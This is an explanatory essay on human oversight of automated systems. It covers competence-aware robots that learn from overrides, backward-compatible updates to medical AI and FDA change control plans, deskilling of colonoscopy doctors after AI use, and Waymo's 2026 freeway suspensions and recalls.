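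The added feature lets the human's permission match the robot's door-opening ability more closely, but does not improve that ability. The robot can then work alone at push doors without gaining the same authority at pull doors.

Real supervisors may be harder to predict. The 2022 paper analysed overrides by two safety drivers in a prototype self-driving car and found that each driver's overrides correlated with different features. The paper states that no single feature had a correlation stronger than 0.4 with any kind of override, but its table lists one of −0.55 for one driver. The same feature and kind of override had a correlation of only −0.17 for the other driver. The paper also suggests that social pressure from cars queuing behind might lead a driver to override a car that is safely waiting to overtake. A system that learns from such overrides would therefore pick up its driver's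 impatience along with information about danger.

### Operators who are tired, busy or badly connected

The original system treats the human as one person whose response probabilities never change. *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) extends it to several operators, each of whom may be tired, busy or on a poor connection. Suppose a robot can take a valuable route across ice only with an expert's help, and half the time only an apprentice is available. The original system would average the two into one operator who succeeds about half the time, so it would never take the route. The extended system takes the route when the expert is available, and hands control to the expert only for the icy part.

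One test was a simulated drone that had to photograph four places while its operator was available, partly available or busy with other drones. The extended system reached 100% level-optimality and the original only 78%. In a separate comparison, in which both systems knew in advance how the operator would respond, the scores were:

| Measure | Original system | Extended system |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the task | 260.0 | 212.6 |
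| Cost to the operator | 143.7 | 24.4 |
| Total | 116.0 | 188.2 |

The extended system scored 18% lower on the task but reduced the burden on the operator by 83%. Its higher total score therefore depends on how heavily the researchers weighted the operator's time. If they had given that time less than about 40% of the weight and both systems had behaved as before, the original system would have had the higher total.

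In a simulated delivery service, the extended system had the lowest average cost on all eight routes, and while learning it contacted operators about half as often as the original. Some of this gain would be hard to get in practice because the simulation always gives the system the operator's true state. A system that mistakes a distracted operator for an attentive one, as BlueCruise did in San Antonio, will rely on help that does not come in time.

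### What the convergence proof requires

Basich and colleagues prove that the system will eventually use the best level in every situation, whatever forecast it starts with. The proof requires that every situation keeps recurring and that the human responds consistently, with fixed probabilities. The human must also be willing to permit each level on the way from the initial one to the best one.

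The system converges on the level of autonomy that suits the human's responses, so those responses have to carry information about the robot's ability. Under supervision, the usual response is to do nothing. The robot cannot distinguish a supervisor who watched and was satisfied from one who was looking at a phone, and its estimate of q falls in either case. In the cost example, supervision without overrides costs only 2, and the robot will next ask to work alone. In San Antonio, a competence-aware system would have counted the driver's inaction in its own favour until the impact. Such a system would do better to count only periods when it had good evidence that the supervisor was watching.

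Both versions of the model also leave out the handover, which Basich and colleagues treat as a separate problem. In the model, an override takes effect within a single step, as if the human were always ready. In the driving experiment, the supervisor protects the car from a collision in the oncoming lane. An oncoming car at 50 km/h covers about 38 metres in an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. If overrides often come too late, the model overestimates the value of supervision.

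Zilberstein calls a semi-autonomous system strong if it always stays in a safe state, even when people respond late or make mistakes. A delivery robot that waits at the kerb for approval can meet this standard, but a car that depends on a timely override while in the oncoming lane does not.

### When the robot's ability changes

Fixed response probabilities also require the robot's ability to stay the same. Basich and colleagues note that a human who starts with wrong expectations will settle into stable responses as long as the robot's capabilities do not change. They leave faster relearning after such a change to future work.

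The earlier example gives an idea of the delay. Suppose a robot has made 100 attempts under supervision, with five overrides, when a scratch on its camera lens makes it so unreliable that the human overrides half its attempts. It should go back to requesting approval once its estimate of q passes 13.3%. If it gives all past attempts equal weight, this takes about 23 more attempts, 11 or 12 of which the human has to override. If it counts only the latest 20 attempts, it takes about four. But with such a short memory, a robot with a true rejection rate of 5% will sometimes request approval needlessly, because it will have three or more overrides in 20 attempts about 8% of the time.

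A robot that has progressed to working unsupervised may never find out if its competence drops, because in the 2020 model it gets no human response at that level. By the end of the driving experiment, the car was performing the whole manoeuvre alone and no longer received responses. The published rule for gated exploration adds levels to the profile and never removes any, so the car would also keep its permission to drive unsupervised after a sensor failed.

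An enhancement causes the opposite problem. If engineers fit the delivery robot with an arm that can open heavy doors, its record still contains the earlier refusals. The robot also stopped exploring once its forecast settled, so it will not ask permission to use the arm. Engineers know when they have installed an arm or an update, so they could reset the forecast for the affected actions and require supervision until new evidence builds up. They have no similar signal for slow wear or a scratched lens, so the robot would need another way to detect its own decline.

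### Robots that forecast their own success

A robot could also estimate its chance of success without relying on a human's reactions. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) calls this machine self-confidence. The system assesses what it knows about the world and itself, and how well it can reason about a task and carry it out. The paper argues that these assessments can provide many useful indicators of competence.

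The indicators help a person only if the person can use them. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, tested this with robot foundation models, general-purpose models that let a robot attempt a wide range of physical tasks on request. People will inevitably request tasks that nobody has tested. The researchers recruited 112 members of the public online and excluded 11. Each participant considered 16 household tasks, such as moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator door, and saw a different combination of four kinds of information for each one:

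- the robot's estimated success rate on the task
- its estimate of the most likely way to fail
- its actual success rate on a similar task
- a way in which it had actually failed at a similar task

The participants rated their confidence that the robot would succeed and then watched a video of a real attempt. The researchers chose a successful or failed attempt at random, with the probability of success set to the robot's real success rate.

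Only the estimated success rate significantly improved participants' predictions, and with it they were right 61.9% of the time. That is a poor result, because the robots succeeded in about 66% of attempts on average, so always predicting success would have been more accurate. But the measure may understate what participants understood, since they weren't asked for a yes-or-no prediction. The researchers counted "agree" and "strongly agree" as predictions of success and all other answers, including "neutral", as predictions of failure.

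Participants misjudged which information helped them. When asked what was useful, 84% chose the actual success rate on a similar task and 79% chose the estimated rate, but only the estimated rate made their predictions more accurate. When participants were fully confident that a robot would succeed, its estimated success rate averaged about 76%, meaning it would fail about one time in four.

Sheidlower and colleagues presented results from real tests as forecasts instead of building a robot that forecasts its own success. These "estimates" were therefore more accurate than a robot's own are likely to be. The participants were lay people, not operators, and did not have to decide whether to supervise the robot, take over or let it continue. The study provides some evidence that a good forecast improves lay people's predictions, but none that it improves operators' decisions.

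Decisions about valuable objects would need very precise forecasts. Suppose that a broken vase is 50 times as bad as having to supervise the robot while it puts the vase away, and that supervision always prevents breakage. Leaving the robot alone is then worthwhile only if it fails less than 2% of the time. Establishing this with 95% confidence would take about 150 attempts without a failure, by the rule used earlier for insulin pumps. The study's sample messages include results such as four successes in five attempts, but even five out of five would be compatible with a true failure rate of 45%. Descriptions of likely failures may help more here, because an owner who knows that the robot tends to drop things can be ready to catch the vase.

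A robot could also use its own forecast of its success rate to detect a decline while it works unsupervised, when there are no human responses to reveal one. If the estimate fell after its camera lens was scratched, the robot could return to supervised work at once. It could do the same after a fall in the robot-health measures that Ramesh and colleagues propose. Researchers could test the forecast by scratching or partly covering the camera and checking whether the estimated success rate falls as far as the real one.

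## When a medical AI model is updated or withdrawn

A doctor who has used the same diagnostic software for a year learns where it is usually right and where it needs checking. An update can suddenly make that knowledge wrong, even if the new version is more accurate. Similarly, a delivery robot's record of which doors it can open may become outdated when engineers fit a better arm, but they can reset that record.

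### A better model and a worse team

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues call an update compatible if it fits users' existing experience of the model. A shorter version of their work, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), describes an experiment in which workers made decisions over 150 rounds with advice from a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. At first the classifier was right 80% of the time, and the workers learned which kinds of case it got wrong. At the 75th round, the researchers replaced it with a version that was right 85% of the time.

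After the classifier was updated, teams did better if the new version made no errors on cases the old one had got right. If it did make such errors, the teams did worse, even though the classifier had improved overall. The teams' performance stabilized once the workers had learned the new pattern of errors. Clinicians might take longer to relearn, because they may wait weeks to find out whether a diagnosis was right.

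Suppose a model judges 100 scans and gets 80 right. Its user knows which kinds of scan make up the other 20 and reads those unaided, so the team gets all 100 right. The new model gets 90 right but fails on 8 of the old 80. If the user's habits stay the same, the team scores 92:

| Scans | Old model | New model | What the user does | Team gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | Right | Right | Accepts the model's answer | 72 |
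| 8 | Right | Wrong | Accepts the model's answer | 0 |
| 18 | Wrong | Right | Reads the scan unaided | 18 |
| 2 | Wrong | Wrong | Reads the scan unaided | 2 |

The model has gained ten scans and the team has lost eight. Bansal and colleagues measure this effect with a compatibility score:

compatibility score = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

The updated model correctly reads 72 of the 80 scans that the old model read correctly, or 90%. The 18 scans on which the model improved don't change the team's result, because the user was already reading them correctly. The 8 new errors are a handover without a takeover request, since the user now has to catch them but hasn't been told.

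Few users know every weakness of a model, so let k be the share of the old model's errors that the user catches. Out of 100 scans, the team got 80 + 20k right before the update and gets 90 + 2k right after it. The update helps the team if k is below 10/18, or about 56%. The team gets ten more scans right if the user is a newcomer who accepts every answer, and its results worsen the most if the user knew the old model best.

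### Training a model to keep its old successes

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that grows with its errors. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for new errors, which in simplified form is

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

With λ at zero, this is ordinary training. A higher λ makes the new version more likely to keep the old version's successes, but sometimes lowers overall accuracy. In tests on three high-stakes classification tasks, ordinary training on more data made the classifiers more accurate, but their compatibility with the earlier versions could still be surprisingly low. Adding the penalty produced updates that were more compatible and still accurate.

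In the scan example, suppose the penalty produces a model that gets 87 scans right and fails on only 2 of the old 80. An expert user with unchanged habits now scores 98 instead of 92, so the team gains six points even though the model is three points less accurate. A newcomer who accepts every answer scores 87 instead of 90.

The best λ therefore depends on the user. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by fitting the penalty to each user. In one test, choosing the best variant for each user improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by 12.7% on average. The gains varied widely, however, and some variants made the trade-off worse for some users. Personalisation would also be awkward in a hospital, because two doctors could get different advice from the same software about the same patient.

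### What the manufacturer and the regulator agree in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in 2022 allows an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it plans to make when it applies to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. According to Healthcare Dive, the FDA has authorised such plans through all three of its main review routes.

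The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency issued on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review. A plan has three parts:

| Part | What the manufacturer sets out |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes it plans and the performance the changed device must reach |
| Modification protocol | How it will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update, with pass marks set in advance |
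| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, singly and together, and how it will reduce the risks |

The changes must stay within the device's intended use. In the December 2024 version of the guidance, FDA recommends including only a "limited number" of them (FDA Law Blog, 2025). People may make the changes manually, or software may make them automatically without human review. The changes may apply to every copy of a device or only to one hospital or patient, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025).

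FDA's 2024 version of the guidance also explains how to test a new model. The test data must never have been part of its training, and should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. They should also represent the device's intended patients in characteristics such as age, sex, ethnicity and severity of disease. A new version that misses its performance criteria falls outside the plan. Selling it anyway would generally be illegal, and FDA could have the device seized.

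The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer with an authorised plan has to follow that plan. The plan resembles the working agreements described earlier, which fix in advance who may change what and under which conditions, but it is between the manufacturer and the regulator. The clinicians whose work will change have no say in it, so they depend on what the manufacturer tells them.

### What clinicians learn about an update

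FDA recommends that a device's labelling, which includes its instructions for use, state that the device has an authorised plan. Users should know that updates may change how well it performs, what data it needs or how to use it. As the manufacturer makes changes, FDA recommends that the labelling also describe

- what has changed, with a summary of current performance, the data behind the change and the evidence for it
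- how the manufacturer made the change
- how users will hear about changes, for example through new instructions or a version history.

A clinician could read all of this without learning which cases have changed. In the scan example, a summary of current performance would include the new model's 90% accuracy, but it could leave out the 8 scans that the model used to get right and now gets wrong, because the recommended information doesn't include a case-by-case comparison of the two versions.

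Manufacturers could make that comparison with little effort by running both versions on the same test data and sorting the results into the four groups in the table above. They could also add a minimum compatibility score to the plan's pass marks.

With only the score, clinicians would know that a tenth of the formerly reliable answers are now wrong, but not which ones, so they would have to recheck all 80 scans to find the 8 errors. If the manufacturer added that all 8 came from an older scanner that produced 12 of the 80 scans, they would need to recheck only those 12. Sometimes nobody can describe a pattern in the new errors, and in those cases releasing a more compatible model is safer than improving the notice.

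The form of the notice also matters, because people see a version history only if they look it up, whereas a level 3 car sounds a warning or vibrates until its driver responds. Updates for single hospitals also mean that a doctor who works at two of them could be using two versions with different weaknesses under the same product name.

The 2022 law also covers degradation. It lets FDA require that a plan include notifying people if the device does not function as intended, with the manufacturer responsible for the notice. Someone has to detect the problem first, which is hard when the software has not changed.

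### Drift without an update

A model's performance can drift because the patients, the equipment or the way staff work have changed since its training. This can happen with software that marks polyps on the video during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Polyps are growths on the bowel lining, some of which turn into cancer. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial of one such product, GI Genius. The paper cautions that the software may miss abnormal tissue in patients with inflammatory bowel disease, because such tissue can look different from what the software learned to recognise.

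The share of these patients can change considerably. Among the patients of the less experienced doctors in the trial, it fell from 25.8% in the first phase to 15.1% in the last. Suppose the share at a clinic instead rises from 15.1% to 25.8%, and the software marks 90% of polyps in patients without the disease but only 60% in those with it. If patients in both groups have the same number of polyps on average, the unchanged software's overall detection rate falls from 85.5% to 82.3%.

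The clinic would have trouble noticing a fall of that size. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the clinic would need about 1,000 polyps, each found independently of the software, because a polyp that both the doctor and the software miss leaves no record. Tracking the mix of patients is much easier, and a large change in that mix could prompt a proper test of the software.

Retraining the model on data from recent patients is the obvious remedy for drift, and a manufacturer can include it in its plan. But the retrained model may fail on cases where users had learned to trust the earlier version, so the update notice should cover new errors as well as the drift that the update corrects.

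Software can also perform worse in routine use than in trials, even without drift. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found at least one adenoma (a polyp that can become cancerous) in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without. Zhou's own unit at Stanford stopped using the AI software GI Genius after three months in which the figures were 40.1% with it and 41.8% without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

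### Polish clinics with the AI switched off

Doctors who have come to rely on a medical AI model may do worse after it is withdrawn than they did before it arrived. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in November and December 2021. The centres were in a trial in which the software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

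The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction to give doctors time to get used to the software. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience. The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

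| Period | AI | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. The doctors found six cancers before and eight after, too few to show a trend.

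Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They did not measure any of these, but they cite two laboratory studies that are consistent with this. In one, doctors' eyes moved less over the colonoscopy video when software was marking polyps. In the other, doctors reading mammograms detected fewer cancers when they expected help from a computer.

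### Was it lost skill?

Bainbridge's argument that operators lose skills they seldom practise does not fit the Polish doctors well. They still did 47% of their examinations without AI, and the study ended about three months after the software arrived. Their attention or effort could have changed that quickly, but they seem less likely to have lost a skill built up over decades.

The patients and the workload also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose by 74%, from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The patients in the second period were slightly younger, and doctors find adenomas less often in people under 60 (14.8% of examinations, against 35.6% in older people). The statistical adjustment used only these two age groups, so it may have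 missed smaller differences in age. It also could not fully account for why patients had come, because the reason was unknown for 37% of them.

Busier doctors may have inspected the bowel more quickly. Zhou points out that the study has no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel lining while pulling the camera out. She also finds it unclear whether the trial had randomly assigned all the patients examined without AI in the second period. The overall detection rate without AI was 25.7%, well below the 35% target for American doctors, so the result may not apply to them.

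The examinations with AI are another reason to doubt that the whole fall in detection came from working without it. Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which the same software raised detection by about a fifth. If nothing else had changed, the rate with AI should have risen from the earlier 28.4% to about 34%, but it was 25.3%. Across all examinations after AI was introduced, with and without it, the rate was 24.0%. A change in patients or a heavier workload would lower the rate both with and without AI. An effect of the software is still possible, because less attentive doctors could also do worse with AI on.

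The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 points. Some of that fall is probably regression to the mean, in which an unusually high result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation and longer-term trends as other possible explanations. This was the only study in which the review found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

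The researchers instead take the detection rate with AI as a sign that randomised trials may have overstated its benefit, because the doctors in them did worse than usual on the examinations without it. AI appeared to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3% compared with examinations done without it in the same period, but detection with AI was no higher than it had been before AI was introduced. Zhou replies that testing this explanation would require checking, trial by trial, whether the doctors who worked without AI had used it before.

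### Thirteen doctors in Norway

Pedersen and colleagues studied 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers had removed it. The doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Seven of them had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other six had done more. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

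| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept about half their gain, but this remaining gain almost disappears once the analysis allows for which doctor did each examination. Three of these seven doctors, all with below-average rates at the start, did fewer than 30 examinations each in the last phase, which raised the group's overall figure. By then the group also had well over a year of extra practice, which could hide a loss of skill.

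The result for the experienced doctors is more comparable with the Polish one. The change was not significant, but the confidence interval does not rule out a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish fall. Three of the six experienced doctors found fewer polyps after the AI was withdrawn than before it was introduced, and three found more.

Pedersen and colleagues attribute the difference between the studies to timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any harm may fade after the software is gone. The studies also used different products and measures of detection. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of both studies, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm that deskilling happens, and that there is no established solution.

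Doctors who learn with AI may not be worse off. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors after their training and found that those who had trained with AI scored better on quality measures. A three-year study by Okumura and others, cited by Pedersen and colleagues, found that detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, though here too doctors may simply have improved with time.

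### Preparing for a withdrawal

The Polish doctors could tell whether the AI was on because it marked its findings on their screen. If working with AI did lower their detection, knowing that it was off was not enough to restore it. A clinic that withdraws its software might therefore need to announce the date and also change how doctors work for a while. For example, it could schedule longer examinations or ask doctors to look twice at part of the bowel. Zhou already takes a second look at the right side when she does not use another technique to see behind its folds.

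Checking each doctor's results would take too long to serve as a warning. A clinic would need about 820 examinations from before the withdrawal and 820 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in one doctor's rate. The Polish doctors averaged 42 each in the three months before they started using the AI, so the 820 examinations after the withdrawal would alone take almost five years. Pooling the results of 20 such doctors would cut this to about three months, but would not show which of them needed help.

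Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work with and without AI in a random order. Such a trial would need to keep measuring performance for some time after the AI is withdrawn to distinguish a lapse in attention, which should fade within weeks, from a loss of skill, which would take practice to rebuild.

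## Waymo's driverless cars on freeways, 2025–2026

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. A clinic that withdraws its polyp-detection software still has a doctor to do the examination, but if Waymo's cars cannot handle a certain kind of road, the company has to keep them off it. Waymo took its cars off freeways in May 2026 and again in November.

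### Permission to drive on freeways

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public on 12 November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes the company's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, as saying that freeway driving is "very easy to learn but very hard to master". Pierre Kreitmann, a Waymo engineering director, attributed the difficulty partly to the greater severity of collisions at higher speeds, and to construction and police activity that can differ from what the cars meet on city streets. The errors of 2026 involved both construction and police.

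The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether automated vehicles may use public roads, while the commission regulates the passenger service. A company must describe its operational design domain to the DMV and get approval before it expands into new areas.

According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), the company's approved domain covers freeways, all speed limits, all hours and all weather except widespread snow or ice on the road. The version that the DMV approved in March 2025 already included freeways, almost eight months before the first public freeway ride. The cars therefore had legal permission to do more than Waymo let them do. Within the approved domain, Waymo may change where and when some or all of its cars drive, so it can enlarge or reduce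 their role without a new permit.

Waymo expanded its cars' role gradually. At first, only some riders had access to freeway rides, according to FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways*. One early passenger said his car stayed mostly in the right-hand lanes and never exceeded the 65 mph (105 km/h) speed limit.

### Closed ramps and gaps between cones

Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. According to Waymo's filing with the federal regulator NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), an internal Field Safety Committee began reviewing the six events on 20 April. The committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its operation detected and responded to closures.

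Despite the improvements, there was a second series of incidents. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes closed for construction. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers had found and dealt with the causes. Waymo paused freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, where they had only just begun.

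According to the filing, this happened either because the software did not recognise the construction zone or because it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the second case, a car might detect the cones and drive between them anyway.

Neither fault would reliably trigger the car's fallback. Waymo says its level 4 cars are designed to reach a safe state by themselves when they meet conditions outside their operating limits. But a car that has not recognised a closed lane has no trigger for stopping or requesting help.

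Passengers may notice a hazard before the car detects it. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes Elliot Slade, who was riding with his fiancée in May when their car drove through a construction zone with police in pursuit. He saw signs, lights and police ahead, but the car sped up. It eventually left the highway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood.

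A rider has few ways to intervene, such as pressing a button that makes the car look for a safe place to pull over or calling Waymo's support staff, who typically answer within 60 seconds. At 65 mph, a car travels about 1.7 kilometres in that time.

During the pause, the cars used other streets, which can make a journey longer and more expensive, and nobody took over the freeway driving. For a whole fleet, withdrawing from a type of road replaces a handover to a driver. This is simpler because no person has to be ready to take the wheel within seconds, but somebody at the company has to notice the problem first. The committee met a day after the events of 19 April and a day after those of 18 May, but it reviewed the single event of 11 April only nine days after it happened, along with the other five.

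### The recall of 3,871 vehicles

Waymo's Safety Board, a second internal body, reviewed the matter on 1 June, asked for more information, and decided on 8 June to conduct a recall. NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 17 June in a letter headed *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026) found no reports of injuries or deaths.

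The recall covered all 3,871 cars that had Waymo's fifth-generation driving system and could use freeways without a driver. Waymo estimated that 100% of them had the defect, although it described only 13 events. A human driver's misreading of a closure indicates little about other drivers, but cars that run the same software share its weaknesses, so a few errors can justify withdrawing the whole fleet.

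In an ordinary recall, the manufacturer must notify owners and dealers. Waymo owns all the cars, so it stated in its filing that no such notice was necessary. The company detected the problem, assessed it, withdrew the cars and repaired them. The formal recall came almost three weeks after the withdrawal, which had already removed the danger.

Waymo amended its filing on 2 July to describe the remedy. New software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow the car whenever it might be in one. The software also improved the car's response to emergency vehicles in these zones. Waymo changed its operations to identify planned construction in advance and to let remote staff help more if a car entered a zone.

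Waymo began installing the software on 16 June, and by 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had it. The company began resuming freeway operations on 25 June. Public freeway rides returned on 29 July, first in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Riders could join a list in the app and be notified when Waymo approved them for freeway trips. They could also check the route before ordering a car.

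This notice let riders decide whether to use a freeway, but they had no way to know how often the updated cars had passed closed lanes correctly. In September, after at most nine weeks of renewed public rides, Waymo extended freeway service to Austin, Texas.

### October and November 2026

The remedy did not solve the problem. Waymo's cars had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to later recall documents reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

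The next day, another Waymo tried to pass two California Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 and briefly drove onto the shoulder. The officers were conducting a traffic break, in which police drive slowly ahead of traffic to hold it back. In the video, an officer swerves in front of the car to slow it down, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

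The June software had improved the response to emergency vehicles only where the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. That improvement may not have applied to a traffic break on an open freeway, even though a human driver would stay behind the police in both situations.

Waymo first responded with a partial withdrawal. *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, reports that on 6 November the company adjusted where its cars could drive to reduce the risk of closed-lane incidents. Three more such incidents followed on 9 November. A partial withdrawal works only if the company can predict where its cars will have trouble, which is hard because lane closures change from night to night.

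On 11 November, the DMV modified Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from all California freeways. Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides in its other markets the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, Associated Press). The order became public on 17 November.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles, over problems with closed freeway lanes and with people directing traffic by hand. The recall over manual traffic control followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the software update for that problem on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. At the end of the month, it was still working on a remedy for the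 closed-lane problem and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

The November recalls included cars with Waymo's newer, sixth-generation system. In June, InsideEVs had expected those cars to be unaffected because their system was different. A new generation can evidently share a weakness with the old one, so each new generation needs its own test at closed lanes.

### Specialists behind the wheel

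Waymo said it would continue freeway testing with "trained autonomous specialists behind the wheel". This put a person back in the driver's seat on freeways, the only kind of road where the company no longer trusted its cars to drive alone.

Press accounts differ on where Waymo may test on freeways with a specialist in the car. The Associated Press describes the DMV's order as barring Waymo from operating and testing driverless vehicles, which seems to allow cars with a specialist. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) mentions such testing only outside California, and the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* describes a ban on freeway testing in general.

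A car with a trained specialist as its driver alerts the specialist when conditions go beyond its operating limits, and the specialist may take over at any time. If the software had not recognised a closure, it would give no alert, and the specialist would have to notice the problem unaided, like the driver of a level 2 car. Specialists have advantages over the BlueCruise drivers described earlier, since they are trained for the job and know to look for cones.

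### What California asked Waymo to prove

The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones where people were working. It noted that the November incidents happened after an earlier restriction and after Waymo took corrective action in response to the events in May. None of the incidents it cited had caused a collision or an injury.

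The DMV's order changed one condition of Waymo's permit and left the rest in force, so Waymo could continue its service on surface streets, where it was providing more than half a million trips a week across all its cities. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, approved of the order and called it "more of a firm hand than we've seen before", as quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). He expected the main commercial effect to be on airport trips.

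The restriction lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken "effective corrective actions". The company has to provide evidence that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. The DMV will then decide whether freeway driving can resume, but it has given no timetable.

In June, Waymo decided for itself that its fix was adequate and put the cars back on freeways. In California, it must now convince someone outside the company before the cars can return. In the other states, where the suspension was Waymo's own decision, it can apparently still decide for itself when to return.

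A company's statement that it has fixed a problem is weak evidence by itself. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because its cars had passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall update had failed, because most of the violations under investigation came after Waymo said it had installed the update.

The DMV has described the condition without giving a number. Suppose it wanted 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one in every 1,000 closures it passes. By the rule used earlier for insulin pumps, the fleet would have to pass about 3,000 closures without entering any. At 100 closures a day, this would take about a month, and the fleet might have to start again after any change to the relevant software.

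Specialists in the cars complicate the count. Waymo notes that trained drivers are more likely to take over in unusual traffic conditions. A specialist who brakes before the cones prevents an entry that the software might have made, so even if the cars passed 3,000 closures without entering one, the software might have failed at many of them without the specialist. Waymo would have to count each takeover near a closure as a failure unless a replay in simulation showed that the car would have stayed out. It would also need to get the location of every closure the cars passed, including those the software did not recognise, from road authorities or people reviewing the video.

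### Why a good average does not settle the matter

Waymo said it was working "diligently and responsibly" with the DMV to resume freeway driving. It described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents" and its recalls as a standard part of its approach to safety. It also claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury than human drivers.

These figures may be of little use for judging safety on freeways, though they may well be right. In January 2026, Waymo said its published comparison measured its driverless crash rates against human benchmarks for surface streets. Most of its experience is also on such streets. The Los Angeles Times found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although the number of accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

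A comparison that included freeways could still hide the problem. Suppose that one mile in every 1,000 runs past a lane closure, and that human drivers have the same injury-crash rate there as elsewhere. On the other 999 miles, Waymo's rate is 18% of the human rate, which is the 82% reduction it claims. At closures, assume its cars are 20 times as dangerous as human drivers. Its overall rate relative to human drivers is then

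0.999 × 0.18 + 0.001 × 20 = 0.20

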